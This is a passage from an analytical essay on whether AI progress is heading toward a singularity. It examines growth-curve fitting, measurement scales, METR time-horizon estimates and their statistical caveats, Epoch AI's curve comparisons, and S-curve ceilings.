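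Such jumps would still lead to a singularity if they continued forever. If every era contained the same number of doublings and was a hundred times faster than the one before, all the eras after the present one would together last only about 1% as long as the present one. The separate exponentials avoid infinity only if the jumps eventually stop or become smaller, and two past jumps are too few to show whether they will.

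### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

William Nordhaus, another economist, looked at modern economic data instead of fitting a curve to the distant past. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", first circulated in 2015, he asked what that data should look like if computing and AI were about to make growth accelerate sharply. Kendiukhov points out that Nordhaus's tests don't distinguish between acceleration that leads to infinity at a finite date and acceleration that doesn't.

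In Nordhaus's model, total growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If it can replace them easily, rapidly improving computers should take over a growing share of the economy and raise growth. Otherwise, the slowly improving sectors will account for a growing share of costs and hold growth back.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He found little sign that consumers were shifting their spending towards the products whose prices were falling fastest, and productivity growth was not speeding up, as it should have been if a singularity were approaching. Some evidence did point towards a singularity, since capital's share of income had been rising and information technology made up a growing part of capital, but both changes were slow enough to put any singularity many decades away.

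These tests can detect a broad acceleration that is already under way. They are less useful for ruling out one that starts in a small sector, because a few AI companies could make a lot of rapid progress before it changed national productivity figures. Nordhaus's data also end before language models had much economic importance.

### Whether AI could restore the broken link

Population growth accelerated for so long because more output led to more people, who had more ideas. Rich societies now have few ways to turn money into many more researchers, since higher incomes no longer lead to larger families and training takes decades. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could be one. Money can buy chips to run more AI researchers, so labour would again grow with resources, as in the models of AI research described earlier.

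The feedback loop could also run much faster with AI researchers than it did with human population growth. Children fed by a better harvest took about two decades to grow up, while a company can start another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has a chip to run it on.

This argument has some historical support. The long acceleration suggests that a feedback loop between ideas and labour can keep speeding up for thousands of years, even if ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's models with several inputs, explosive growth was the normal result once every input, including technology, could grow through reinvestment. The population loop broke because people chose to have fewer children, a change that need not affect AI.

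But AI would restore only one link, and an accelerating loop needs all of them. The old loop failed because parents changed their behaviour, whereas people in 1960 had argued about whether food and natural resources would run out. Roodman acknowledges that his own model also leaves out changes in behaviour, since it assumes that people reinvest output at fixed rates. Companies and governments choose how much of the wealth from AI to spend on more AI research, and they could change that share well before any asymptote.

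Even if AI restored the feedback loop behind the earlier growth curves, the dates forecast from those curves would not apply. Von Foerster's 2026 and Roodman's 2047 depend on constants estimated from centuries in which new researchers had to be born and raised. A loop that ran on chips would have its own growth exponent and delays, which would have to be estimated from data on AI.

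## When infinity is a product of the measuring scale

Von Foerster counted people and Roodman counted dollars, but AI capability has no agreed unit. The choice of unit can determine whether progress looks steady, exponential or faster than exponential. On some scales, an ordinary achievement gets an infinite score.

### One chess program on three scales

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their odds of winning. As Ord explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. A player with twice an opponent's strength has two-to-one odds of winning, and doubling the odds always takes about 120 Elo points.

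Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 120 points a year. If we ignore draws, its record develops like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning improves by less each year after the first. Ord complains that some papers contrast chess, where AI supposedly improves only linearly, with fields where it improves exponentially, but that contrast may come entirely from the units.

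### What taking logarithms changes

| How A grows | How log A grows |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | In a straight line |
| As e^(0.05t^2) | As t^2 |
| Double-exponentially | Exponentially |
| Hyperbolically, with a singularity at t* | As -log(t* - t), with a singularity at t* |

The second and third rows are superexponential if we measure A, but not if we measure log A. So "AI progress is superexponential" has no definite meaning unless we specify the scale.

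A singularity is more robust to a change of scale. If a measure A passes every finite level before some time t*, so does log A. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

They can still give very different impressions before that point. In the earlier example, 1 divided by the number of years left until 2030, the quantity rises from 1 to 525,600 between one year and one minute before the end, while its natural logarithm rises only from 0 to about 13. The quantity itself has a local exponent of 2 throughout, but the local exponent of its logarithm stays below 1 until about four and a half months before the end. A researcher working in logarithms would therefore spend most of that last year collecting evidence against a singularity, even though the quantity was approaching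 one.

### Mean time between failures

Two measures can differ on whether there is a singularity if one of them has a ceiling. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability.

Suppose an AI system does one-hour jobs one after another and gets 90% of them right. It fails once every ten jobs on average, so its mean time between failures is 10 hours. Its developers then raise its accuracy by one percentage point a month.

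| Month | Accuracy | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 7.5 | 97.5% | 40 hours |
| 8.75 | 98.75% | 80 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The doublings take 5 months, then 2.5, then 1.25, so the growth is exactly hyperbolic, with a growth exponent of 2, as in Solomonoff's scenario of ever faster computers. The measure reaches infinity in month 10, but this only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on one-hour jobs.

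Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way of measuring. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the one at the centre, which makes it an essential singularity.

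The example depends on the last errors being as easy to remove as the earlier ones. If the developers instead halved the failure rate every five months, the mean time between failures would double every five months forever. Many real systems never reach a failure rate of zero, but reaching it would not be paradoxical.

Ord thinks effective compute could have a similar problem. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. On other problems, performance might level off no matter how much effective compute a system had. Effective compute could then go to infinity without producing an AI that was better than people at everything.

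### How test results become a time horizon

METR's time horizon also turns success rates into a length of time. The original method, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out in full, fits this equation to each model's results:

log(p/(1 - p)) = α - β log2(t).

Here t is how long a task takes people, p is the model's chance of completing it, and p/(1 - p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β (unrelated to the β in Jones's equation) is how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

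Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is two hours. The model then has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% for tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* likewise found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

In this equation, α behaves like an Elo rating. If α rises by a fixed amount each year while β stays the same, the horizon grows exponentially.

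A few extra successes can therefore double the horizon. METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January. If their lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 18 hours, they would cover 16 doublings, with about 14 tasks in each. A model that solved 14 more tasks, or 6% of the total, would double its horizon.

The real tasks are less evenly spread. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025, which is an average of seven per doubling. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

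### What an infinite horizon would mean

In some forecasts, including the AI 2027 timelines model, the time horizon reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would be much like an infinite mean time between failures.

If β stays at 0.6, a model whose horizon is a thousand times the length of a task completes that task about 99.7% of the time. As the horizon goes to infinity, the chance of success approaches 100% for tasks of every length. The model would be perfectly reliable at the kind of work METR tests, mostly self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. It might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas. Another AI might be far more capable even at software, solving harder problems with much less computing power.

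An infinite horizon might not require perfect reliability. If β fell to zero, success would no longer depend on task length, and a model that completed 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon.

Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would do much to shorten generation times, which a real singularity would require, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the AI's speed.

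The estimate would also become infinite if a model solved every task in the set, because a longer horizon would always make a perfect score more likely. The model might still fail at a task twice as long as any in the set. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a milder form of this problem in another test. GPT-6 Astra answered 37 sets of questions without writing out its reasoning and got at least 98% right on ten of them, which made the usual curve a poor way to estimate its horizon.

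### The longest tasks METR can measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that models failed. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings.

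Modelling choices that used to matter little also began to affect the results. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note from METR, estimates that treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task would cut 50% time horizons by 10% to 15%.

Ord puts the practical limit at 16 hours of human time, which he says is the length of the longest tasks. The limit may be less sharp, because METR's original set included a payment-processing program that took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. But there were too few tasks that long for a reliable estimate, and METR also used 16 hours as the cut-off in its warning.

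In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, but based that judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

A METR researcher had anticipated this in March, predicting in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year, and guessing that horizons would exceed 100 hours by then.

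Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, which raised the limit on what the scale can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The update also included work that needs judgement, where time horizons are much less help. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from ratings like these.

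### Marcus and Davis's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think the whole vertical axis of METR's graph makes little sense. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praise the care that went into the tasks but call the combination of duration and accuracy arbitrary.

How long people take to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Marcus and Davis suspect that someone could assemble two reasonable collections of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks more than anything about GPT-4. They also ask where songwriting should go on the graph, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen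 worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years. Software may also not be representative of other work, partly because AI companies have probably put special effort into it.

METR has an answer to the word-counting example, because it would treat counting the words in a long passage, like solving a thousand separate mathematics problems, as a short task done many times. Songwriting is a harder case. METR mostly avoids such work because no program can score a song, so its graph can't support claims about songwriting.

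For software, researchers can test whether human time is a sensible measure of difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian did so with METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted success better on tasks they had held back. Human time was a good guide to how difficult tasks are for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes. The curve is almost flat across that large range, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

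Marcus and Davis are partly right about their own example, because GPT-4's four minutes falls within the flat stretch. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the difficulty of the tasks AI could do rose at a steady rate, its horizon would double unusually fast while it crossed the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards, so a temporary fall in doubling times can come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend, though.

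### Whether capability has a natural scale

A more general objection is that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. To say that AI capability is accelerating, we would need a unit that also represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on its scale, and it isn't clear that one exists.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. Counting each hour as the same amount of progress leads to the strange conclusion that this seven-hour gain was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is an unremarkable 1.3 doublings, but exponential growth also becomes a straight line.

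The exponential trend might even reflect something about people more than about AI. Suppose the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If an AI improved by equal steps of difficulty, its horizon would then grow exponentially.

Switching to the ECI doesn't solve the problem. The spacing of its points depends on Epoch AI's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, differing only in position and steepness. Both the ECI and the time horizon seem to have sped up in 2024, but they may not independently confirm each other. Step-by-step reasoning models and many new tests of multi-step reasoning arrived at about that time. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones did, both lines would have steepened even without faster progress.

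### The case for human working time

These objections apply to the time horizon as a measure of capability in general. They are weaker against the narrower claim that AI can do longer tasks than before, because an hour of skilled work is a meaningful unit whether or not "capability" has a scale.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein explains why METR chose its unit. By 2025, models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can do, yet they often failed at everyday errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how few people can solve a problem would not show this weakness, so METR wanted a measure closer to the number of actions a task requires.

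The host, Daniel Filan, objected that solving a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, yet people who know how can do it in about the same time. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. So we can learn from a two-hour horizon how long the work is, but little about how much knowledge it takes.

The other main defence is that the trend doesn't depend on one set of tasks. According to METR, horizons have grown exponentially in other domains too, though from different levels. For visual computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* makes the same point in response to concerns about noise: recent measurements may depend on a handful of tasks, but the evidence for exponential growth includes six years of data and replications elsewhere.

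If every horizon were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would be unaffected, because the line on a logarithmic plot would move up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time would be wrong as well as the horizons.

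The recent trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks than the long-term one. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the change of tasks alone made recent progress look about a fifth faster.

Errors that grow over time also change the slope, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's graph has such an error. At 80% reliability, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style figures from ECI scores. But he also found that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the doubling time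 for real research work is longer than the one on METR's graph.

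## Which curves fit the public record of AI progress

Public benchmark scores and METR's time horizons, which start with models from 2019, are the main evidence for the shape of the whole curve, because they go back further than the internal figures from OpenAI and Google. They show fairly clearly that progress in software and mathematics sped up in about 2024, but it is much less clear whether doubling times have kept shrinking since then.

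### Later starting dates give shorter doubling times

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates that focus on newer models give shorter doubling times. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1) for the models METR had tested on its enlarged task set.

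| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 6.1 |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025, up to August | 4.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 6.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 |
| *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* | Enlarged task set, up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 |

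Some people quote 3.5 months for recent models, which is roughly halfway between METR's January estimates since 2023 and since 2024.

METR's January estimates of the doubling time get shorter as the starting date gets later. Steadily shrinking doubling times would produce this pattern, but so would a single speedup. If the horizon doubled every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 5.4 months measured from the start of 2019, 4.2 months from the start of 2023 and 3.5 months from the start of 2024.

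The choice of starting date matters a lot for forecasts. If the best horizon is five hours, it reaches about 16 hours a year later with a seven-month doubling time, and 40 hours with a four-month doubling time. Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the forecasts already looked much too conservative.

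But progress can be faster than the long-run trend without a sudden leap. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but the best models then had horizons of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

Newsroom America reported that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The same article gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months, which matches estimates for recent models rather than the seven months METR first reported.

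### Epoch AI's eight curves

A curve with enough adjustable constants can follow past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judges curves by how well they predict later results. The study, published in April, uses four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
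- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. It took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon grows exponentially, and every other curve also describes faster growth than its name suggests. In the table, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

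| Curve | Equation | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and others | A different a and b for each group | Two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| One line, or two joined at a bend | The data decide whether there is a bend, and where | One exponential, or a change from one to another |
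| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly superexponential growth |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct^2 | Superexponential growth, with no singularity |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Superexponential growth, with no singularity |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t0 - t) | Growth to infinity at time t0 |

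The p in the power law differs from the growth exponent p in dA/dt = kA^p. The quadratic describes growth like that in the earlier example, where the monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%.

If the logarithm of the time horizon follows a hyperbola, the horizon itself grows like e^(1/(t* - t)), as in the equation dA/dt = A(log A)^2. This is a more explosive kind of singular growth than ordinary hyperbolic growth, which would make the logarithm grow like -log(t* - t). None of the eight curves has the latter shape, so a poor result for Epoch AI's hyperbola wouldn't rule out ordinary hyperbolic growth in the horizon.

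To test the curves, Epoch AI first fitted each one to only the earliest results, using at least four or five. It measured how far each curve missed the later results, then added the next result and repeated the test. For the time horizon, the first fit used results up to January 2024. The main comparison used errors over the following six months, a period long enough to count as forecasting but short enough to leave results to check against.

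More frequent model releases can make a curve through the releases look steeper even if progress is no faster. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with daily values for the best available model. The broad conclusions were the same. It also removed single results, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

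Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to non-reasoning models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast, so their time horizon took about a third to half as long to double.

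Two straight lines describe a change from one exponential to a faster one, without leading to a singularity or implying a third, steeper line. But this is weaker evidence against continuing acceleration than it may seem. On each of the three measures, several curves that bend upward fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Its analysts also knew by 2026 when progress had sped up, so they could choose a dividing line that a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw.

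The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Companies trained models to reason step by step, used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and let models use more computing power to answer each question. The curves can't show how much each change contributed, which makes it harder to judge whether the faster trend can last.

WeirdML was the exception and showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at the kind of coding WeirdML tests, with few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change of pace.

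Epoch AI warns against assuming that AI progress has sped up as much in other fields. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hard to improve their models. Both also suit reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. Choosing a new research direction, for example, is harder to train this way, because it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good. METR found exponential trends in other fields, but a field can have an exponential trend without having sped up in 2024.

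### A hyperbola and an exponential on equal terms

In 2025, a LessWrong contributor fitted a hyperbola and an exponential to METR's time horizons for models up to GPT-5, and reported that the hyperbola fitted much better. Another contributor checked the code and found the comparison unfair, because it had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms.

Fitting a curve to the horizons themselves gives most weight to the newest models. A 20-minute error on a two-hour horizon counts far more than a one-minute error on a two-minute horizon, although the second error is proportionally larger. Fitting the logarithms treats equal percentage errors alike, so the old models count as much as the new ones. Both methods are legitimate, but a curve fitted to the logarithms will nearly always look worse on ordinary axes, where the newest models dominate.

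The second contributor therefore fitted each curve both ways and added up the squared errors in the horizons.

| What the curve was fitted to | Error of the exponential | Error of the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Logarithms of horizons | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The original claim was based on an error of 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. With the same method for both curves, the exponential had the smaller error each time. The first contributor agreed and corrected the post.

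This result is stronger evidence against a sharply curved hyperbola than against a gentle one. The fit with an error of 0.21 made the horizon proportional to 1/(t* - t)^2, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.5, so each doubling took 29% less time than the last. A hyperbola whose doubling time shrank by only 10% with each doubling would stay much closer to an exponential over the same record. A double exponential looked almost identical to the exponential and had nearly the same error.

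In a similar comparison in March 2025, METR reported that an exponential fit the data on models from early 2019 to that month much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But those data include only about a year of the faster trend, so they could hardly show whether it was still accelerating.

### Four futures from one record

The LessWrong reanalysis that found a doubling time of 4.3 months also compared four curves for AI ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. On its ability scale, a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four curves fitted the results on METR's enlarged task set about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows the average dates at which each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets.

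| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three curves differ by about ten months on when AI will reach a one-month horizon, and by two and a half years on when it will reach a 125-year horizon. Each curve's range is calculated as if the curve's shape were right, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the shape itself. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* acknowledges that the ranges are also too narrow because the analysis treats METR's human working times as exact.

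A fifth curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a specific date. A Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates for the singularity and used the data to revise it. The range hardly changed, so the data gave almost no information about when a singularity might come, which is different from evidence that there won't be one.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would help distinguish the curves, and guessed that an exponential and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis then included the older models, but the four shapes still scored about equally well. The older models also added a visible bend to the trend, which a single smooth curve did not fit well.

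That bend is a reason to be cautious about all these comparisons between smooth curves. Epoch AI's best predictions came from a model with two straight lines, and neither LessWrong analysis included such a model. If the pace really changed once, a smooth accelerating curve can fit better than a single exponential just because it is the only alternative tested. The curve would spread that one change over the whole record and wrongly project continued acceleration.

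### Few tasks behind each point

Testing more models won't necessarily settle which curve fits, because METR tests them on the same tasks. The original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. If those were unusually easy for AI, METR would overestimate the time horizons of all models in that range. The trend line would bend upward, and testing more models on the same tasks would only make the bend look more convincing.

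The enlarged task set reduced this problem but didn't remove it. With the original tasks, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its best estimate, or a little over two doublings. With the new tasks, it was still 2.3 times the best estimate.

The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Most of the longest tasks have only estimates, so the points for the newest models are the least reliable, and they matter most for deciding whether the line is still bending.

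Estimates at 80% reliability vary even more. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the LessWrong reanalysis put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The random-task figure is lower because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hardest ones pull down the success rate. METR's statistician had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated noise in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

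Even an error that didn't change the doubling time would shift forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. If growth is exponential, the reanalysis's forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of one month is February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and October 2030 for tasks picked at random.

### Fitting a date for the singularity

Cam Pedersen's tongue-in-cheek *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) shows how easily curve fitting can produce a date. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola, k/(t* - t) + c, to each of five series: scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark; the number of tokens a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot; and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. Each series had its own k and c, but all five shared one singularity date, t*.

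When Pedersen searched for the singularity date that gave the smallest total error, the best fit was always the latest date the program was allowed to try. This happened because straight lines fitted most of the series best, and a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is almost straight over a few years.

Pedersen then fitted a hyperbola to each series separately and kept only those where the fit was best at a particular date and got worse if the date was moved earlier or later. Only the count of papers on emergence met this test. Its best fit was on a Tuesday in 2034, which Pedersen announced to the millisecond, with a countdown. Removing that series moved the date back to the limit of the search, while removing any of the others made no difference. When a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date.

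The data don't establish either half of the joke conclusion, that human excitement about AI was heading for infinity while AI itself improved steadily. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they are bound to flatten, and the Copilot series had only two points, which a curve with two adjustable constants fits perfectly. The selection method is also biased towards finding a singularity. If someone tests enough noisy series and keeps only those that point to a date, at least one may well do so by chance.

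The same difficulty affects serious attempts to fit a date. Over a short record, almost all the information about the date comes from the curve's bend, which is much harder to measure than its slope. Suppose the time horizon doubles six times in two years, and we draw Epoch AI's hyperbola through the first and last points on a logarithmic plot. At the midpoint, the curve passes half a doubling below the straight line between those points if the asymptote is five years after the end of the record, and about a seventh of a doubling below if it is 20 years after. So a 15-year difference in the date changes the horizon at the midpoint by only 28%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR chose not to fit an S-curve for a similar reason, because small changes in the data would shift its ceiling wildly.

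Published doubling times also show the problem. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls linearly with calendar time and reaches zero at the singularity. Suppose the doubling time was 185 days in the middle of 2024 and 135 days at the start of May 2025, using Greenblatt's figures. It fell by 50 days in ten months, so at that rate it would reach zero in August 2027. If the second figure should have been 150 days, the projected date moves to November 2028. If it should have been 120 days, the projected date was last month. But if the doubling time dropped once, to 135 days, and then stayed there, both of Greenblatt's figures are right and the growth curve has no singularity.

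## S-curves and inputs that cannot keep growing

The doubling time of AI's time horizon could also stop shrinking and start to lengthen. Many people expect this because nothing real grows forever and every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. That is almost certainly true of AI, and growth on a curve heading for infinity would have to slow too. But forecasters also need to know how high the ceiling is and when growth will slow, which they can't work out from this general rule.

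### How a ceiling stays hidden

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe populations with limited resources. Its equation is

dA/dt = kA(1 - A/M),

where M is the ceiling. The factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling that A has yet to fill. It is close to 1 at first, so growth is almost exponential, and it falls to zero as A approaches M. The solution is

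A = M/(1 + e^(-k(t - t_m))).

Here t_m is the date of the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and A has reached half its ceiling.

The percentage growth rate is k(1 - A/M), so when A is 1% of the ceiling M, growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential. The table shows a quantity that would double every four months without a ceiling.

| Doubling | Growth rate at the start, compared with a pure exponential | Time taken |
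|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% of the ceiling | 1% lower | 4.06 months |
| From 2% to 4% | 2% lower | 4.12 months |
| From 4% to 8% | 4% lower | 4.25 months |
| From 8% to 16% | 8% lower | 4.5 months |
| From 16% to 32% | 16% lower | 5.2 months |
| From 32% to 64% | 32% lower | 7.7 months |

The first three doublings take about 13 days longer than they would without a ceiling. Nobody could detect a delay that small in METR's record, because the estimate for a single model can be wrong by a factor of two. Nearly all the visible slowing comes in the last three doublings.

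Early data therefore provide very little information about the ceiling. Suppose two quantities start at 1 with the same k, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After a year they reach 7.5 and 7.9. After three years they reach 84 and 339, while a pure exponential would reach 512. METR declined to fit an S-curve for this reason, and also saw no evidence that the exponential trend was slowing.

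### A hyperbola with a ceiling

Adding a ceiling to hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2 gives

dA/dt = kA^2(1 - A/M).

The percentage growth rate is now kA(1 - A/M), which rises until A reaches half its ceiling. Doubling times therefore keep shrinking almost to the end, whereas under the logistic equation they lengthen from the start, though only slightly at first.

Suppose A starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000, and would become infinite in month 24 if there were no ceiling. The first doubling takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. The eighth takes about 3.5 days and the ninth, which brings A to 512, about 2.2 days. A tenth doubling is impossible because it would take A past its ceiling. A passes half its ceiling about four days after the date when it would have become infinite, and 99% of it about four days after that. Someone who had extrapolated the hyperbola would have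 predicted the timing of the explosion almost exactly, but would have expected A to grow without limit instead of levelling off at 1,000.

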